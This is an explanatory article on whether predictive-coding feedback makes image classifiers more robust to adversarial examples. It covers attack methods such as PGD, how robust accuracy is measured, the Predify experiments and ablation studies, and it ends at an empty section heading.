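# Predictive coding and generative feedback as defences against adversarial examples

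## What these networks are meant to do, and how attacks on them are measured

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "panda" or "stop sign". Most classifiers are feedforward, meaning the image passes through a stack of layers once, from the pixels up to the label. Some researchers have added top-down connections, through which a higher layer predicts the activity of the layer below it. The difference between that prediction and the lower layer's actual activity drives a correction, and the network repeats this process for several rounds before giving its final answer. Generative feedback means top-down connections that learn to reconstruct lower-layer activity or the image itself. Predictive coding is a theory of the brain, and a family of algorithms, that provides one rule for the correction.

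Much of the interest in these designs comes from the hope that they will resist adversarial examples, which are images deliberately altered in small ways to make a network misclassify them. Ordinary classifiers fail on such images. In *Predify*, Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021) added predictive-coding feedback to two standard classifiers and reported that attacks succeeded less often as the rounds of correction went on. How much such a result shows about security depends on how the attacker worked and what the feedback is supposed to undo.

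### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for a very small change that would produce a wrong label. They found a hard-to-see change that worked for every image they tried, in every network they studied.

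These changes are very different from random noise. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% with perturbations whose standard deviation was about 0.06. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% of them were still classified correctly. The direction of a change matters far more than its size, so a network that copes well with random noise may still fail completely against an attacker.

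*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) explains that an adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. Contrary to a common misunderstanding, the change does not have to be invisible, so researchers need a separate rule for how much the attacker may alter the input. This rule is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon).

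The usual rule caps the change to any single pixel value, measured by the L-infinity norm. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour pictures in ten classes, consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Under a budget of 8/255, the attacker may move each number up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Some papers write the same budget as 8 or 0.031. Others use the L2 norm, which caps the length of the whole perturbation and lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels. Both rules assume that a change this small leaves the true class the same, but nobody checks this for each image.

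### One step of an attack, and what robust accuracy records

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients. The gradient here gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the model's loss (a number that is high when the model is wrong) would rise if that value went up a little. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to change the image so that the loss rises.

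The standard way to do this is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack of the field. One attack step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ the altered image after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the weights, $L$ the loss and $\alpha$ the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by exactly $\alpha$, or stays the same where the gradient is zero. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any value outside the budget $\mathcal{S}$ back within it. Suppose one pixel value started at 100, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. If the value is 107 after several steps and the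 gradient is positive, the next step takes it to 109 and the projection lowers it to the limit of 108. The attacker updates all pixels at once, computes a new gradient at the resulting image, and repeats the process. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) had introduced a quicker attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is the same procedure with a single step of size ε. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead picks a wrong class and changes the image to raise that class's probability.

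Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still labels correctly after the attack. The figure describes a model and an attack together, as the results that Mądry and colleagues published for one CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255 make plain:

| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, with gradients from a copy trained on ordinary images | 86.0% |
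| PGD, 7 steps, with gradients from an independent copy trained the same way | 64.2% |
| FGSM, with the network's own gradients | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, with the network's own gradients | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, with the network's own gradients | 45.8% |

An evaluator who took gradients from the wrong copy would have measured 86% robust accuracy for this network, almost the same as its accuracy on clean images. With the right gradients and more steps, the figure is 46%. Any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a better attack can only lower it. The risk of overestimating robustness is especially high for networks with feedback, because the output before feedback and the output after several rounds of feedback are different functions of the image, with different gradients.

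Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD is close to the strongest possible gradient-based attack, because many runs from random starting points, up to 100,000 for a single image, ended at very similar loss values. They ran those experiments on feedforward networks with exact gradients, so their argument does not apply to a PGD attack that follows the gradient of something other than the model's final output.

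Their own defence was adversarial training. At every training step the trainer runs an attack such as PGD on the current model and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the resulting adversarial images. Formally this is a minimisation over weights of a maximisation over perturbations:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The method costs accuracy on clean images. The architecture that Mądry and colleagues used reaches 95.2% after ordinary training.

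Other defences are still judged against adversarial training. Evaluators now usually rely on AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of attacks that researchers widely regard as the most reliable test, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026). Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust models compared in *VanillaBench* (2026) have robust accuracy of 27% to 64% and clean accuracy of 82% to 94%, while the undefended reference model reaches 99.44% on clean images. In *Auto-ART* (2026), robust accuracy ranges from 43.21% to 70.69% across ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for such defences; the range differs from *VanillaBench*'s because the models differ. Feedback designs that claim robustness on this benchmark should be compared with these figures. Choksi and colleagues concede that their own networks, which had no adversarial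 training, remain far from the best defences.

### Predictive coding: prediction, error, correction

In 1999, Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published the model that most of these designs borrow from. They wanted to explain why some neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to a short line but weakly when the line extends beyond the patch of the visual field that the neuron covers. On their account, these neurons carry prediction errors. A higher area that takes in more of the scene predicts a long line well, so the error is small.

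The model has an image $I$, a layer of activity $r$ that represents the image's causes, and a matrix of top-down weights $U$. The layer predicts the image as $f(Ur)$, where $f$ is a simple nonlinear function. A still higher layer in turn predicts $r$, and its prediction is $r_{td}$ (for "top-down"). Choksi and colleagues write the quantity that the network lowers, its energy, as

$$E = a\,|I - f(Ur)|^2 + b\,|r - r_{td}|^2$$

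The first term is the error in predicting the image from $r$, the second the error in predicting $r$ from above. The constants $a$ and $b$ set how much each error counts. In the 1999 model they are the inverse variances of the noise at each level, so a noisier signal gets less weight. (The original also contains terms that keep activity and weights small, which Choksi and colleagues leave out for simplicity.)

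With the weights fixed, the activity moves down the gradient of the energy:

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = a\,U^{T} f'\,(I - f(Ur)) + b\,(r_{td} - r)$$

where $f'$ is the slope of $f$, and the step size absorbs a factor of 2. The first part moves $r$ towards values that explain the image better, the second towards what the higher layer expects. One round of this is an inference iteration.

A network with one pixel and one unit illustrates the arithmetic. Let $f$ be the identity, $U = 2$, $a = b = 1$, and the step size be 0.1. The pixel is $I = 1.0$, the activity starts at $r = 0.2$, and the higher layer predicts $r_{td} = 0.4$. The unit predicts a pixel of 0.4, so the error below is 0.6, the error above is 0.2, and the energy is 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.40. The update is 0.1 × (2 × 0.6 + 0.2) = 0.14, which takes $r$ to 0.34. The unit now predicts 0.68, and the energy has dropped to about 0.106. The next two iterations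 give 0.41 and 0.445, each halving the remaining distance to the fixed point at 0.48, where the two errors' contributions to the update cancel. The fixed point lies between 0.5, which would predict the pixel exactly, and 0.4, which would match the higher layer's prediction.

If an attacker raises the pixel to 1.1, the unit without the higher layer settles at 0.55 instead of 0.5, a shift of 0.05. With the higher layer still predicting 0.4, the unit settles at 0.52 instead of 0.48, a shift of 0.04, so the feedback has reduced the shift by a fifth. But the higher layer gets its information from the same altered image. If the attack has pushed its prediction to 0.5, the unit settles at 0.54, a shift of 0.06, which is larger than the shift without feedback.

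As the toy case shows, low energy means only that the layers agree with each other and with the image, so the label can still be wrong. In both Rao and Ballard's model and that of Choksi and colleagues, the image stays fixed while the layers above it change. The perturbation therefore affects every iteration, and the network can at best partly counteract it.

Stenlund (2025), in *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning*, describes two processes that lower the energy, which he defines as half the sum of squared errors, with no weighting constants. Inference changes the activity for one image while the weights stay fixed. Learning then changes the weights slightly, so that later images start from a better model. Only inference runs when a trained classifier receives an attacked image. Choksi and colleagues train all their weights by backpropagation, the usual method,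 and take only the inference process from predictive coding, whereas other networks also use the local prediction errors to learn their weights.

### The defence hypothesis

Why should any of this help against an attacker? Choksi and colleagues describe the effect of their iterations as a "projection towards the learned manifold", and they place it beside earlier defences that used generative models to move an input back towards the training data. Laid out as an argument, the idea runs like this:

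1. Natural images occupy a thin region, a manifold, within the space of all possible pixel arrays. A network that has learned from such images represents roughly where this region lies, both among images and among the activity patterns in its layers.
2. An adversarial perturbation moves the image, or the activity it causes, off the manifold.
3. Feedback that has learned only from clean images makes predictions that lie near the manifold, so each correction pulls the activity back, towards the place where the clean image would have put it.
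4. Therefore the classifier ends up reading nearly the activity that the clean image would have caused, and gives the right label.

Experiments test different parts of the idea that feedback pulls a network's activity back toward the manifold of clean data. Researchers can test whether feedback pulls activity back at all by adding random noise to an image and tracking the distance between the network's reconstruction and the clean original over the iterations. This does not show whether adversarial perturbations leave the manifold, because random noise almost certainly does, but an attacker may choose a perturbation that does not. Correction is harder in designs whose feedback starts from the predicted class, because a successful attack makes that class wrong. Networks that use their predictions to clean the image itself test the pull on pixels instead of internal activity. Varying the number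 of iterations shows whether the pull continues in the right direction or stalls.

Attacks that take account of the feedback test the claim that perturbations leave the manifold. Such an attack searches the whole perturbation budget for a change that still fools the network after the feedback has corrected it. If it finds one, either the change never left the manifold or the feedback could not bring it back to the right place. Robust accuracy under an attack that ignores the feedback measures only how well the network resists the perturbations that attack finds.

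Early work gave some reason to doubt that adversarial examples leave the manifold. Szegedy and colleagues described them as low-probability "pockets" in the manifold that the network represents, which random sampling around an image rarely hits. Pulling an input towards the manifold may not correct an adversarial example that already lies within it.

The hypothesis also does not cover perturbations that move an image to another class's part of the manifold. Feedback would not correct such a change. It would reconstruct a plausible frog from an image of a different animal and settle there. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) offers evidence that some perturbations do go partly this way. Averaging the perturbations computed from several neural networks revealed shapes that people can recognise, frog-like ones in one case, and some perturbations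 added features of a different class to the image. The paper does not rule out other causes of misclassification. A budget of 8/255 is seldom enough to change one animal completely into another in the pixels, but the hypothesis also concerns activity in the layers, where a small change in the pixels can produce a large one. If an attack gives the upper layers the activity that a typical frog would cause, their predictions will be those of a correctly functioning network shown a frog, and only the lowest layers will register a mismatch.

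### The biological motive

The designers also expect feedback to help because brains have it. According to *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, every feedforward connection in the visual cortex has one or more connections of other kinds running alongside it. The paper's introduction draws on earlier work to link this recurrent processing to ambiguous or complex scenes.

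The most direct evidence on hard images comes from monkeys. In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution*, Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, the area at the top of the object-recognition pathway, and tested how well feedforward networks predicted the neurons' responses. The networks' top layers accounted for about 50% of the image-driven variance in the earliest part of the response, but less than 20% between 150 and 200 milliseconds after the image appeared. The neural population came to represent the identity of the object in many of the study's "challenge" images during this later window. Kar and colleagues conclude that recurrent computation matters for recognising objects. However, the images were not adversarially optimised, and a late response that a feedforward model cannot predict need not come from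 predictive coding.

Elsayed and colleagues tested people on adversarial images. They built perturbations that fooled an ensemble of ten classifiers, each with an added first stage that blurs the image roughly as the retina does. They showed the images to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast random patterns, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale, four times the usual limit. The changes were visible, but people with unlimited time still judged the class to be the same.

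The experiment had two controls. In one, the experimenters flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its general statistics but should remove its effect on the class. In the other, they showed an object from neither class, such as an aeroplane in a session about cats and dogs, perturbed it towards one of the two, and recorded which wrong answer people gave. They found that adversarial images that transfer between classifiers influence the choices of people under time pressure.

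Elsayed and colleagues showed the images briefly, partly to limit the time for recurrent and top-down processing, which should make the brain behave more like a feedforward network. But people with more time may resist such images for reasons other than feedback, because a short exposure also leaves less time to gather evidence from the image, rules out a second glance, and lowers accuracy on clean images too. The experimenters never switched feedback on and off while holding the rest constant. They also couldn't compute gradients through a human brain, so their subjects faced only transferred attacks. Attacks of that kind left Mądry's network at 64% or 86% accuracy, while attacks using its own gradients brought it to 46%. Neither study shows that feedback protects people from adversarial perturbations, and nobody knows how people would fare against a white-box attack.

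### Inference iterations and attack steps

An attack on a network with feedback involves two loops, and papers often use the word "steps" for both. In the inner loop, the network makes a feedforward pass on a fixed image and then runs its inference iterations, which many papers call timesteps. In the outer loop, the attacker changes the image once per attack step.

An attacker might use 40 steps of PGD against a network that runs 5 inference iterations per image. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps on MNIST, with a step size of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. At each step, the network makes its feedforward pass and runs its 5 iterations on the current image, then the attacker computes a gradient and changes the pixels. The network starts afresh on the changed image. Over the whole attack, the image changes 40 times and the network runs 200 inference iterations, 5 on each version.

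The result of an attack depends heavily on where the attacker takes the gradient. A first-pass attack takes it from the output before any feedback has acted, so the network's 5 iterations don't affect the choice of perturbation, whether the attack runs for 40 steps or 400. An end-to-end attack computes each of its 40 gradients from the final output back through all 5 iterations, which requires unrolling the loop into one deep feedforward computation. Even then, the gradient can be useless to the attacker while adversarial examples still exist, a condition known as gradient obfuscation.

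The "ten steps" in a claim that a network is "robust at ten steps" could therefore be ten inference iterations, twice as many as the network above uses, or ten attack steps, which would be a fairly weak attack.

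## Adding predictive-coding iterations to a trained classifier

One direct test of whether feedback helps is to add it to a trained classifier without changing the classifier's weights. Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues did this with one network in a 2020 workshop paper, *Brain-Inspired Predictive Coding Dynamics Improve the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. Choksi and colleagues added a second network in *Predify*, presented at NeurIPS in 2021. Before any feedback acts, their networks produce the same outputs as the originals, so any later change in accuracy must come from the iterations.

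### Building the feedback

Choksi and colleagues started from two classifiers already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. VGG16 is a plain stack of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. EfficientNetB0 is newer and more accurate (77.3% against 71.6% on clean validation images). The versions with feedback are called PVGG16 and PEfficientNetB0.

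They cut each network, except for the final layers that output the label, into consecutive blocks, five for VGG16 and eight for EfficientNetB0. Block $n$ outputs the activity $e_n$, and $e_0$ is the image. Each block gets a decoder that takes $e_n$ and produces $d_{n-1}$, a reconstruction of $e_{n-1}$. The decoder is a deconvolution, a layer that turns a small, coarse array with many channels into a larger, finer one. For example, the lowest decoder in PVGG16 turns 64 channels of activity into a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels.

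To train the decoders, Choksi and colleagues froze the classifier's weights and minimised the total reconstruction error over ImageNet:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \lVert e_n - d_n \rVert_2^2$$

This loss doesn't use the labels or any predictive-coding iterations. The image goes up through the blocks once, each decoder makes one reconstruction, and training adjusts the decoder's weights to reduce the error. Training usually took fewer than five passes through the dataset, or seven to eight hours on one graphics processor. After that, all the weights stay fixed.

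They had two practical reasons for training on a single step. Training through 5 or 10 iterations would have required unrolling the network, which is expensive for something as large as VGG16. And the coefficients that control the iterations have no effect on a single step, so one set of decoders serves for any choice of them. (An earlier predictive-coding network by Wen and colleagues, whose feedback weights learned to classify at the final iteration, was close to chance until that iteration.)

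The drawback is that training does not reward the network for classifying better after feedback than before it. The decoders are trained only on clean images, and the upper blocks never receive activity altered by feedback during training. Any robustness must therefore be a by-product of reconstructing clean images well.

### The update rule, with one unit worked through

When the network receives an image, it first makes an ordinary forward pass, which sets the starting activity of every block. Each iteration then updates the blocks from the bottom to the top:

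$$e_n(t+1) = \beta\, F_n\big(e_{n-1}(t+1)\big) + \lambda\, d_n(t) + (1-\beta-\lambda)\, e_n(t) - \alpha\, \nabla \epsilon_{n-1}(t)$$

$F_n$ stands for the block's own trained layers. The rule has four terms:

- The feedforward term, with weight $\beta$, is what the block would compute from the current activity of the block below.
- The feedback term, with weight $\lambda$, is the reconstruction of this block's activity by the decoder above it. The top block has no decoder above it and so receives no feedback.
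- The memory term keeps part of the block's previous activity.
- The error-correction term, with weight $\alpha$, uses $\epsilon_{n-1}$, the mean squared difference between $e_{n-1}$ and its reconstruction $d_{n-1}$. It moves $e_n$ in the direction that would make that reconstruction more accurate.

In their first experiments, Choksi and colleagues set $\beta = 0.8$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$ for every block, which leaves a weight of 0.1 for the memory term.

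Consider a network with one pixel and one unit in its first block. The pixel is 1.0 and the feedforward weight is 0.6, so the unit starts at 0.6. Its decoder has weight 1.5 and reconstructs the pixel as 0.9, which is 0.1 too low. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the unit is −2 × 1.5 × 0.1 = −0.3. Suppose that the block above predicts that the unit should be at 0.4. The update is then

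$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6 - 0.01 \times (-0.3) = 0.48 + 0.04 + 0.06 + 0.003 = 0.583$$

If the prediction from above stays at 0.4, the next iteration gives 0.582 and the unit hardly moves after that. The feedback has lowered the unit by 0.018, although the prediction was 0.2 below its starting value.

Subtracting the old activity from both sides of the rule shows why the movement is so small:

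$$e_n(t+1) - e_n(t) = \beta\,(F_n - e_n) + \lambda\,(d_n - e_n) - \alpha\,\nabla\epsilon_{n-1}$$

The feedforward value has eight times the weight of the prediction from above, so without error correction the unit would settle one ninth of the way from the feedforward value to the prediction. The error-correction term moves it back up slightly, because a higher activity reconstructs the pixel better.

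Because the image stays fixed, an attacker's perturbation enters the first block at every iteration, with a weight of 0.8. If the attacker raises the pixel to 1.1, the feedforward value rises from 0.60 to 0.66. With the prediction from above still at 0.4, the unit settles at 0.636 instead of 0.582, a shift of 0.054. Without feedback the shift would be 0.06, so feedback reduces it by a tenth. The correction can build up over several blocks, since each passes its corrected activity upwards, so the reduction across the whole network may be larger. But the reduction depends on the attack leaving the prediction from above unchanged.

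The feedforward term is the main difference from Rao and Ballard's 1999 model, in which information about the image reaches a layer only through the error in reconstructing it. In Predify, most of that information arrives through the classifier's own trained layers, and error correction supplements it. Choksi and colleagues added the term because it made training more stable in their experiments. Setting $\beta$ to zero gives an update of the same form as Rao and Ballard's. Setting $\alpha$ to zero leaves a network with feedforward and feedback signals but no error correction, similar to a theory of the cortex that David Heeger proposed in 2017.

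Comparing values of $\alpha$ between papers requires accounting for how the gradient is scaled. Because $\epsilon_{n-1}$ is an average over all the elements of the lower block, its gradient shrinks as that block gets larger. Choksi and colleagues multiply the gradient by $\sqrt{K^2/C}$, where $K$ is the number of elements in the lower block and $C$ is the number that one unit can influence. For the lowest decoder of PVGG16, $K$ is 150,528 and $C$ is 75, which gives a factor of about 17,000, so an $\alpha$ of 0.01 has a much larger effect than it appears to.

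### Random noise

The first experiment tested the claim that feedback pulls activity back towards what the clean image would have caused. Choksi and colleagues added Gaussian noise of increasing standard deviation σ to the ImageNet validation images and recorded accuracy before any feedback and after 15 iterations:

| Noise level σ | PVGG16, before feedback | PVGG16, 15 iterations | PEfficientNetB0, before feedback | PEfficientNetB0, 15 iterations |
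|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.63% | 71.47% | 77.29% | 75.35% |
| 0.5 | 35.61% | 38.59% | 57.66% | 56.24% |
| 0.75 | 16.69% | 18.46% | 37.11% | 41.05% |
| 1.0 | 5.59% | 7.05% | 17.03% | 23.59% |

PVGG16 gains between 1.5 and 3 percentage points at every noise level and loses almost nothing on clean images. PEfficientNetB0 gains 6.6 points under the heaviest noise but loses about 2 points on clean images and 1.4 points at σ = 0.5. The paper's claim that both networks improve progressively under noise therefore does not hold for PEfficientNetB0 at σ = 0.5 after 15 iterations. Neither network recovers most of the accuracy lost to noise. At σ = 1.0, PEfficientNetB0 has lost 60 points and feedback restores fewer than 7 of them.

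They also measured the distance between each clean image and the picture that the lowest decoder produced from its noisy version. This distance fell over the iterations at every noise level, although the decoders had not been trained on noisy images. The decrease was small, however. For PVGG16 at σ = 1.0, the mean squared distance fell from 0.898 to 0.842, compared with 0.224 for an image without noise. The iterations therefore removed about 8% of the 0.674 that noise had added. The same calculation for PEfficientNetB0 gives just over 1%.

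PEfficientNetB0's image improved less than PVGG16's, but its accuracy improved more, which suggests that cleaner pixels are not the main cause of the gain in accuracy. The gain more likely comes from the activity of the upper blocks, which the classification layers take as input. Choksi and colleagues measured the correlation distance between each block's activity for a noisy image and its activity for the same image without noise. This distance fell consistently over the iterations in every block of both networks.

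The defence hypothesis assumes that predictive-coding iterations pull activity towards its clean state. These measurements support that assumption, but only for random noise. Choksi and colleagues did not report these distances for attacked images.

### Blur, fog and other corruptions

The next test used ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and several sorts of noise, at five levels of severity. Its summary score, the mean corruption error, averages the network's error rates over all the corruptions, each relative to a reference network's error. A lower score is better.

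With the fixed coefficients, feedback reduced the error for four kinds of additive noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle) but did not improve the overall score. Choksi and colleagues then tuned the coefficients on images with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, using 2,000 images for PVGG16 and 4,050 for PEfficientNetB0. They chose the values that gave the lowest classification loss averaged over four iterations. They tuned PVGG16 as a whole and PEfficientNetB0 one block at a time.

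After tuning, the overall score improved in both networks. Scores are measured relative to AlexNet, an older network that is the usual reference for this benchmark. Over the iterations, PVGG16 improved from 0.893 to 0.884, or about 1%, and PEfficientNetB0 from 0.694 to 0.682, or about 2%. The tuned values also differ considerably from the ones chosen by hand. PVGG16's lowest block has $\beta = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, so it carries over most of its activity from one iteration to the next. In PEfficientNetB0, one block has a feedback weight of 0.25 and another has 0.01.

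Tuning on one kind of noise and testing on the other 18 is a fair check that the gain is not confined to the tuning noise. It also shows how sensitive the method is to its coefficients, because with the same decoders and classifier, whether the benchmark's overall score improved depended on a handful of them per network.

Choksi and colleagues also added feedback to a version of EfficientNetB0 that other researchers had trained with adversarial examples, and which was already more robust to corruptions. The overall corruption score improved again, by less than half a percent. They tested this network only on corruptions, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding feedback to an adversarially trained network makes it more robust to attacks.

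### The adversarial test

For the attacks, Choksi and colleagues selected 1,000 ImageNet validation images that the network classified correctly at every iteration. They ran only targeted attacks and gave each image the same target class at every iteration. They used four combinations of attack and network, all from Foolbox, a standard library of attacks:

- the basic iterative method (BIM), which works like PGD but starts from the original image, with the L-infinity norm, on both networks;
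- PGD from a random starting point, with the L2 norm, on PEfficientNetB0;
- HopSkipJump, an attack that uses no gradients and relies only on the network's decisions, on PEfficientNetB0 with 100 images.

The coefficients were fixed at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.01. The main results give each attack's success rate at each iteration minus its success rate before feedback. On average, this difference became more negative over the iterations, but the trend reversed for a few perturbation sizes.

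The subtraction makes the effect of feedback easy to see but hides the attacks' absolute success rates. The paper's appendix plots the uncorrected rates, which show how large the gains are relative to the attacks' overall success. In the table below, the gap between the lowest and highest rates at each budget is the largest possible gain from feedback.

| Network and attack | Budget ε | Lowest and highest success rate over the iterations |
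|---|---|---|
| PVGG16, BIM, 20 attack steps | 0.001 | 1.7% to 2.2% |
| | 0.003 | 52.4% to 56.3% |
| | 0.005 | 89.6% to 90.4% |
| PEfficientNetB0, BIM, 20 attack steps | 0.003 | 24.2% to 27.6% |
| | 0.004 | 44.9% to 52.6% |
| | 0.005 | 63.7% to 73.5% |
| | 0.01 | 95.3% to 97.6% |
| PEfficientNetB0, PGD (L2), 100 attack steps | 0.7 | 34.2% to 38.0% |
| | 1.0 | 65.1% to 72.9% |
| PEfficientNetB0, HopSkipJump | 0.05 | 14% to 17% |
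| | 0.1 | 68% to 75% |
| | 0.3 | 98% to 99% |

BIM reached its target on more than 95% of the images, whether or not feedback had acted, at a budget that is a third of the common 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual in such tests. The largest possible gain in the table is 9.8 points, at a budget of 0.005. Choksi and colleagues describe the change as a slight shift of the curves, meaning that the attacker needs a slightly larger perturbation. They say they drew the main figure at budgets near the steepest part of each curve, where a slight shift produces the largest difference in success rate.

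Using only images that the network classified correctly at every iteration separates changes in resistance to attack from changes in clean accuracy, which also varies over the iterations. But this selection leaves out every image that the iterations cause the network to get wrong, such as those behind PEfficientNetB0's loss of 2 points on clean images. It also favours images that the network classifies comfortably, which are probably harder to attack than average. The resulting figures aren't robust accuracies and can't be compared with those on the leaderboards.

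Targeted attacks keep the attacker's goal the same at every iteration, even though the network's decision boundaries move. They are also harder than untargeted attacks, because the attacker has to produce one particular wrong label out of 999 instead of any wrong label. If the network assigns the image to some other wrong class, the attack counts as a failure even though the network has misclassified the image. A success rate of 64% therefore means that the network gets at least 64% of the images wrong, and probably more.

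HopSkipJump doesn't need gradients, so it can test whether feedback only made the gradients less useful. If that were all feedback did, the attack should do as well after the iterations as before. Its success rate fell from 75% to 68% at one budget, but with 100 images that is a difference of seven images. The differences at the other two budgets were three images and one, and all three are too small to rule out chance. Choksi and colleagues also do not state whether the gradients in the BIM and PGD attacks ran through every iteration, so it is unclear how well those results apply to an attacker who knows the whole network.

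Their networks remain far from the best defences, probably, they say, because they used neither adversarial training nor coefficients tuned for each attack. They expect that adding either would help. The experiments do support the narrower claim that, for these two networks and these attacks, running a few iterations after the forward pass makes the classifier slightly harder to fool.

### Which term does the work

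Predify's update rule combines four terms, and the Predify experiments change all of them together. *On the role of feedback in visual processing* (Alamia, Choksi and colleagues, 2021) studies the terms separately, mostly in a small network with three convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and ten output classes. Each convolutional layer is its own block, with a decoder that reconstructs the layer below. The paper uses different letters for the coefficients, so the names here follow the four terms of Predify's rule.

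They mainly used an optimiser to choose the coefficients. After training the classifier and the decoders on clean images, they froze all the weights and adjusted only the coefficients, separately for each type and level of noise and from ten random starting points each time. The optimiser gave more weight to both feedback and error correction as the noise increased. Removing the feedback term reduced accuracy under heavy noise, especially Gaussian noise.

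They also compared the small network with ordinary feedforward ones, including versions with larger filters, more channels or more layers, and the networks with feedback did better at every noise level. The comparison somewhat favours feedback, because the feedforward networks were trained only on clean images, while the feedback networks had coefficients fitted to the noise in question. Four coefficients are far fewer than a network's weights, but fitting them still gave the feedback networks information about the noise that the feedforward ones lacked.

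Alamia and colleagues also found that the network was less robust to noise when they trained the feedback weights for classification, together with the forward weights and through 10 iterations, than when they trained the feedback weights for reconstruction. This supports Predify's choice of reconstruction training, at least on a small network.

For the adversarial test, they set the coefficients by hand and froze them. They unrolled every network for 10 iterations so that all had the same depth, then ran targeted L-infinity attacks, using BIM and PGD from a random start. They measured the median perturbation needed to fool the network rather than the success rate at a chosen budget. This avoids choosing a budget at which the difference happens to look large, but it gives no information about the images that are easiest to fool.

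| Network | Feedforward | Feedback | Memory | Error correction | Median perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | baseline |
| With error correction only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 or 2 | about the same |
| With feedback only | 0.33 or 0.3 | 0.33 or 0.5 | 0.33 or 0.2 | 0 | larger |
| With feedback and error correction | 0.3 | 0.33 or 0.5 | 0.33 or 0.2 | 1 | larger than baseline, slightly smaller than with feedback only |

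Alamia and colleagues conclude that top-down feedback helps against attacks and that error correction does not. The networks with feedback also have a memory term and less feedforward weight than the baseline, but these changes can't account for the difference by themselves. Every block starts at its feedforward value. Without feedback or error correction, mixing that value with the memory of it in any proportion leaves it unchanged, so the network would remain identical to its forward pass.

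Error correction probably fails, according to the paper, because the prediction errors that travel upwards carry the perturbation, and the decoders, trained on clean images, have not learned to account for it. In the one-pixel example, the error-correction term moves the unit towards whatever activity best reconstructs the input image, including the attacker's change. Raising the pixel by 0.1 shifts the settled unit by 0.053 without error correction, by 0.054 with $\alpha = 0.01$, and by 0.058 with $\alpha = 0.1$, which is nearly as large as the 0.06 shift in the plain forward pass.

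Error correction therefore has different effects under random noise and under attack. The optimiser increased it as noise grew, but under attack it either didn't help or did slight harm. Coefficients tuned on noisy images may therefore be poor choices against an adversary, and Choksi and colleagues tuned theirs on Gaussian noise. However, they ran their attacks with the untuned coefficients, and their $\alpha$ of 0.01 was a hundred times smaller than the value of 1 that Alamia and colleagues tested, so error correction probably did little harm.

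Of the two parts of Rao and Ballard's predictive-coding update, only the pull towards the prediction from above helped against attacks. This pull also had much more influence in these tests than in Predify's. With equal feedforward and feedback weights, a unit settles halfway between the two values. With a feedforward weight of 0.3 and a feedback weight of 0.5, it settles five eighths of the way towards the prediction, compared with one ninth of the way in Predify. The stronger feedback might explain why the effect was visible in a simple bar chart, but the two studies differ in network size, dataset and measure, so their effects can't be compared directly.

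The ablations under adversarial attack covered only the three-layer network. Alamia and colleagues tested deeper networks only under noise, using a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and an EfficientNetB0 on ImageNet. One set of coefficients shared by all blocks gave a reliable but marginal gain. Separate coefficients for each block gave much larger gains, about 6% on average for ResNet18 at the most severe noise level and over 20% for EfficientNetB0 under the heaviest Gaussian noise. The optimiser put the most feedback in the lower blocks and almost none at the top.

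Choksi and colleagues fitted these coefficients to each noise type and level. They report that ResNets always became more robust to noise when the coefficients could be tuned for each noise type, but they struggled to find one set that worked for all types. Someone deploying a classifier can't know in advance what kind of noise the next image will contain, and an attacker can choose a perturbation for which the coefficients are wrong.

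The journal version, *On the role of feedback in image recognition under noise* (Alamia, Mozafari and colleagues, 2022), also mentions adversarial attacks in its full title, but its abstract reports results only under noise. These are higher accuracy than the equivalent feedforward network and a growing reliance on top-down predictions as noise increases.

### Other architectures and newer designs

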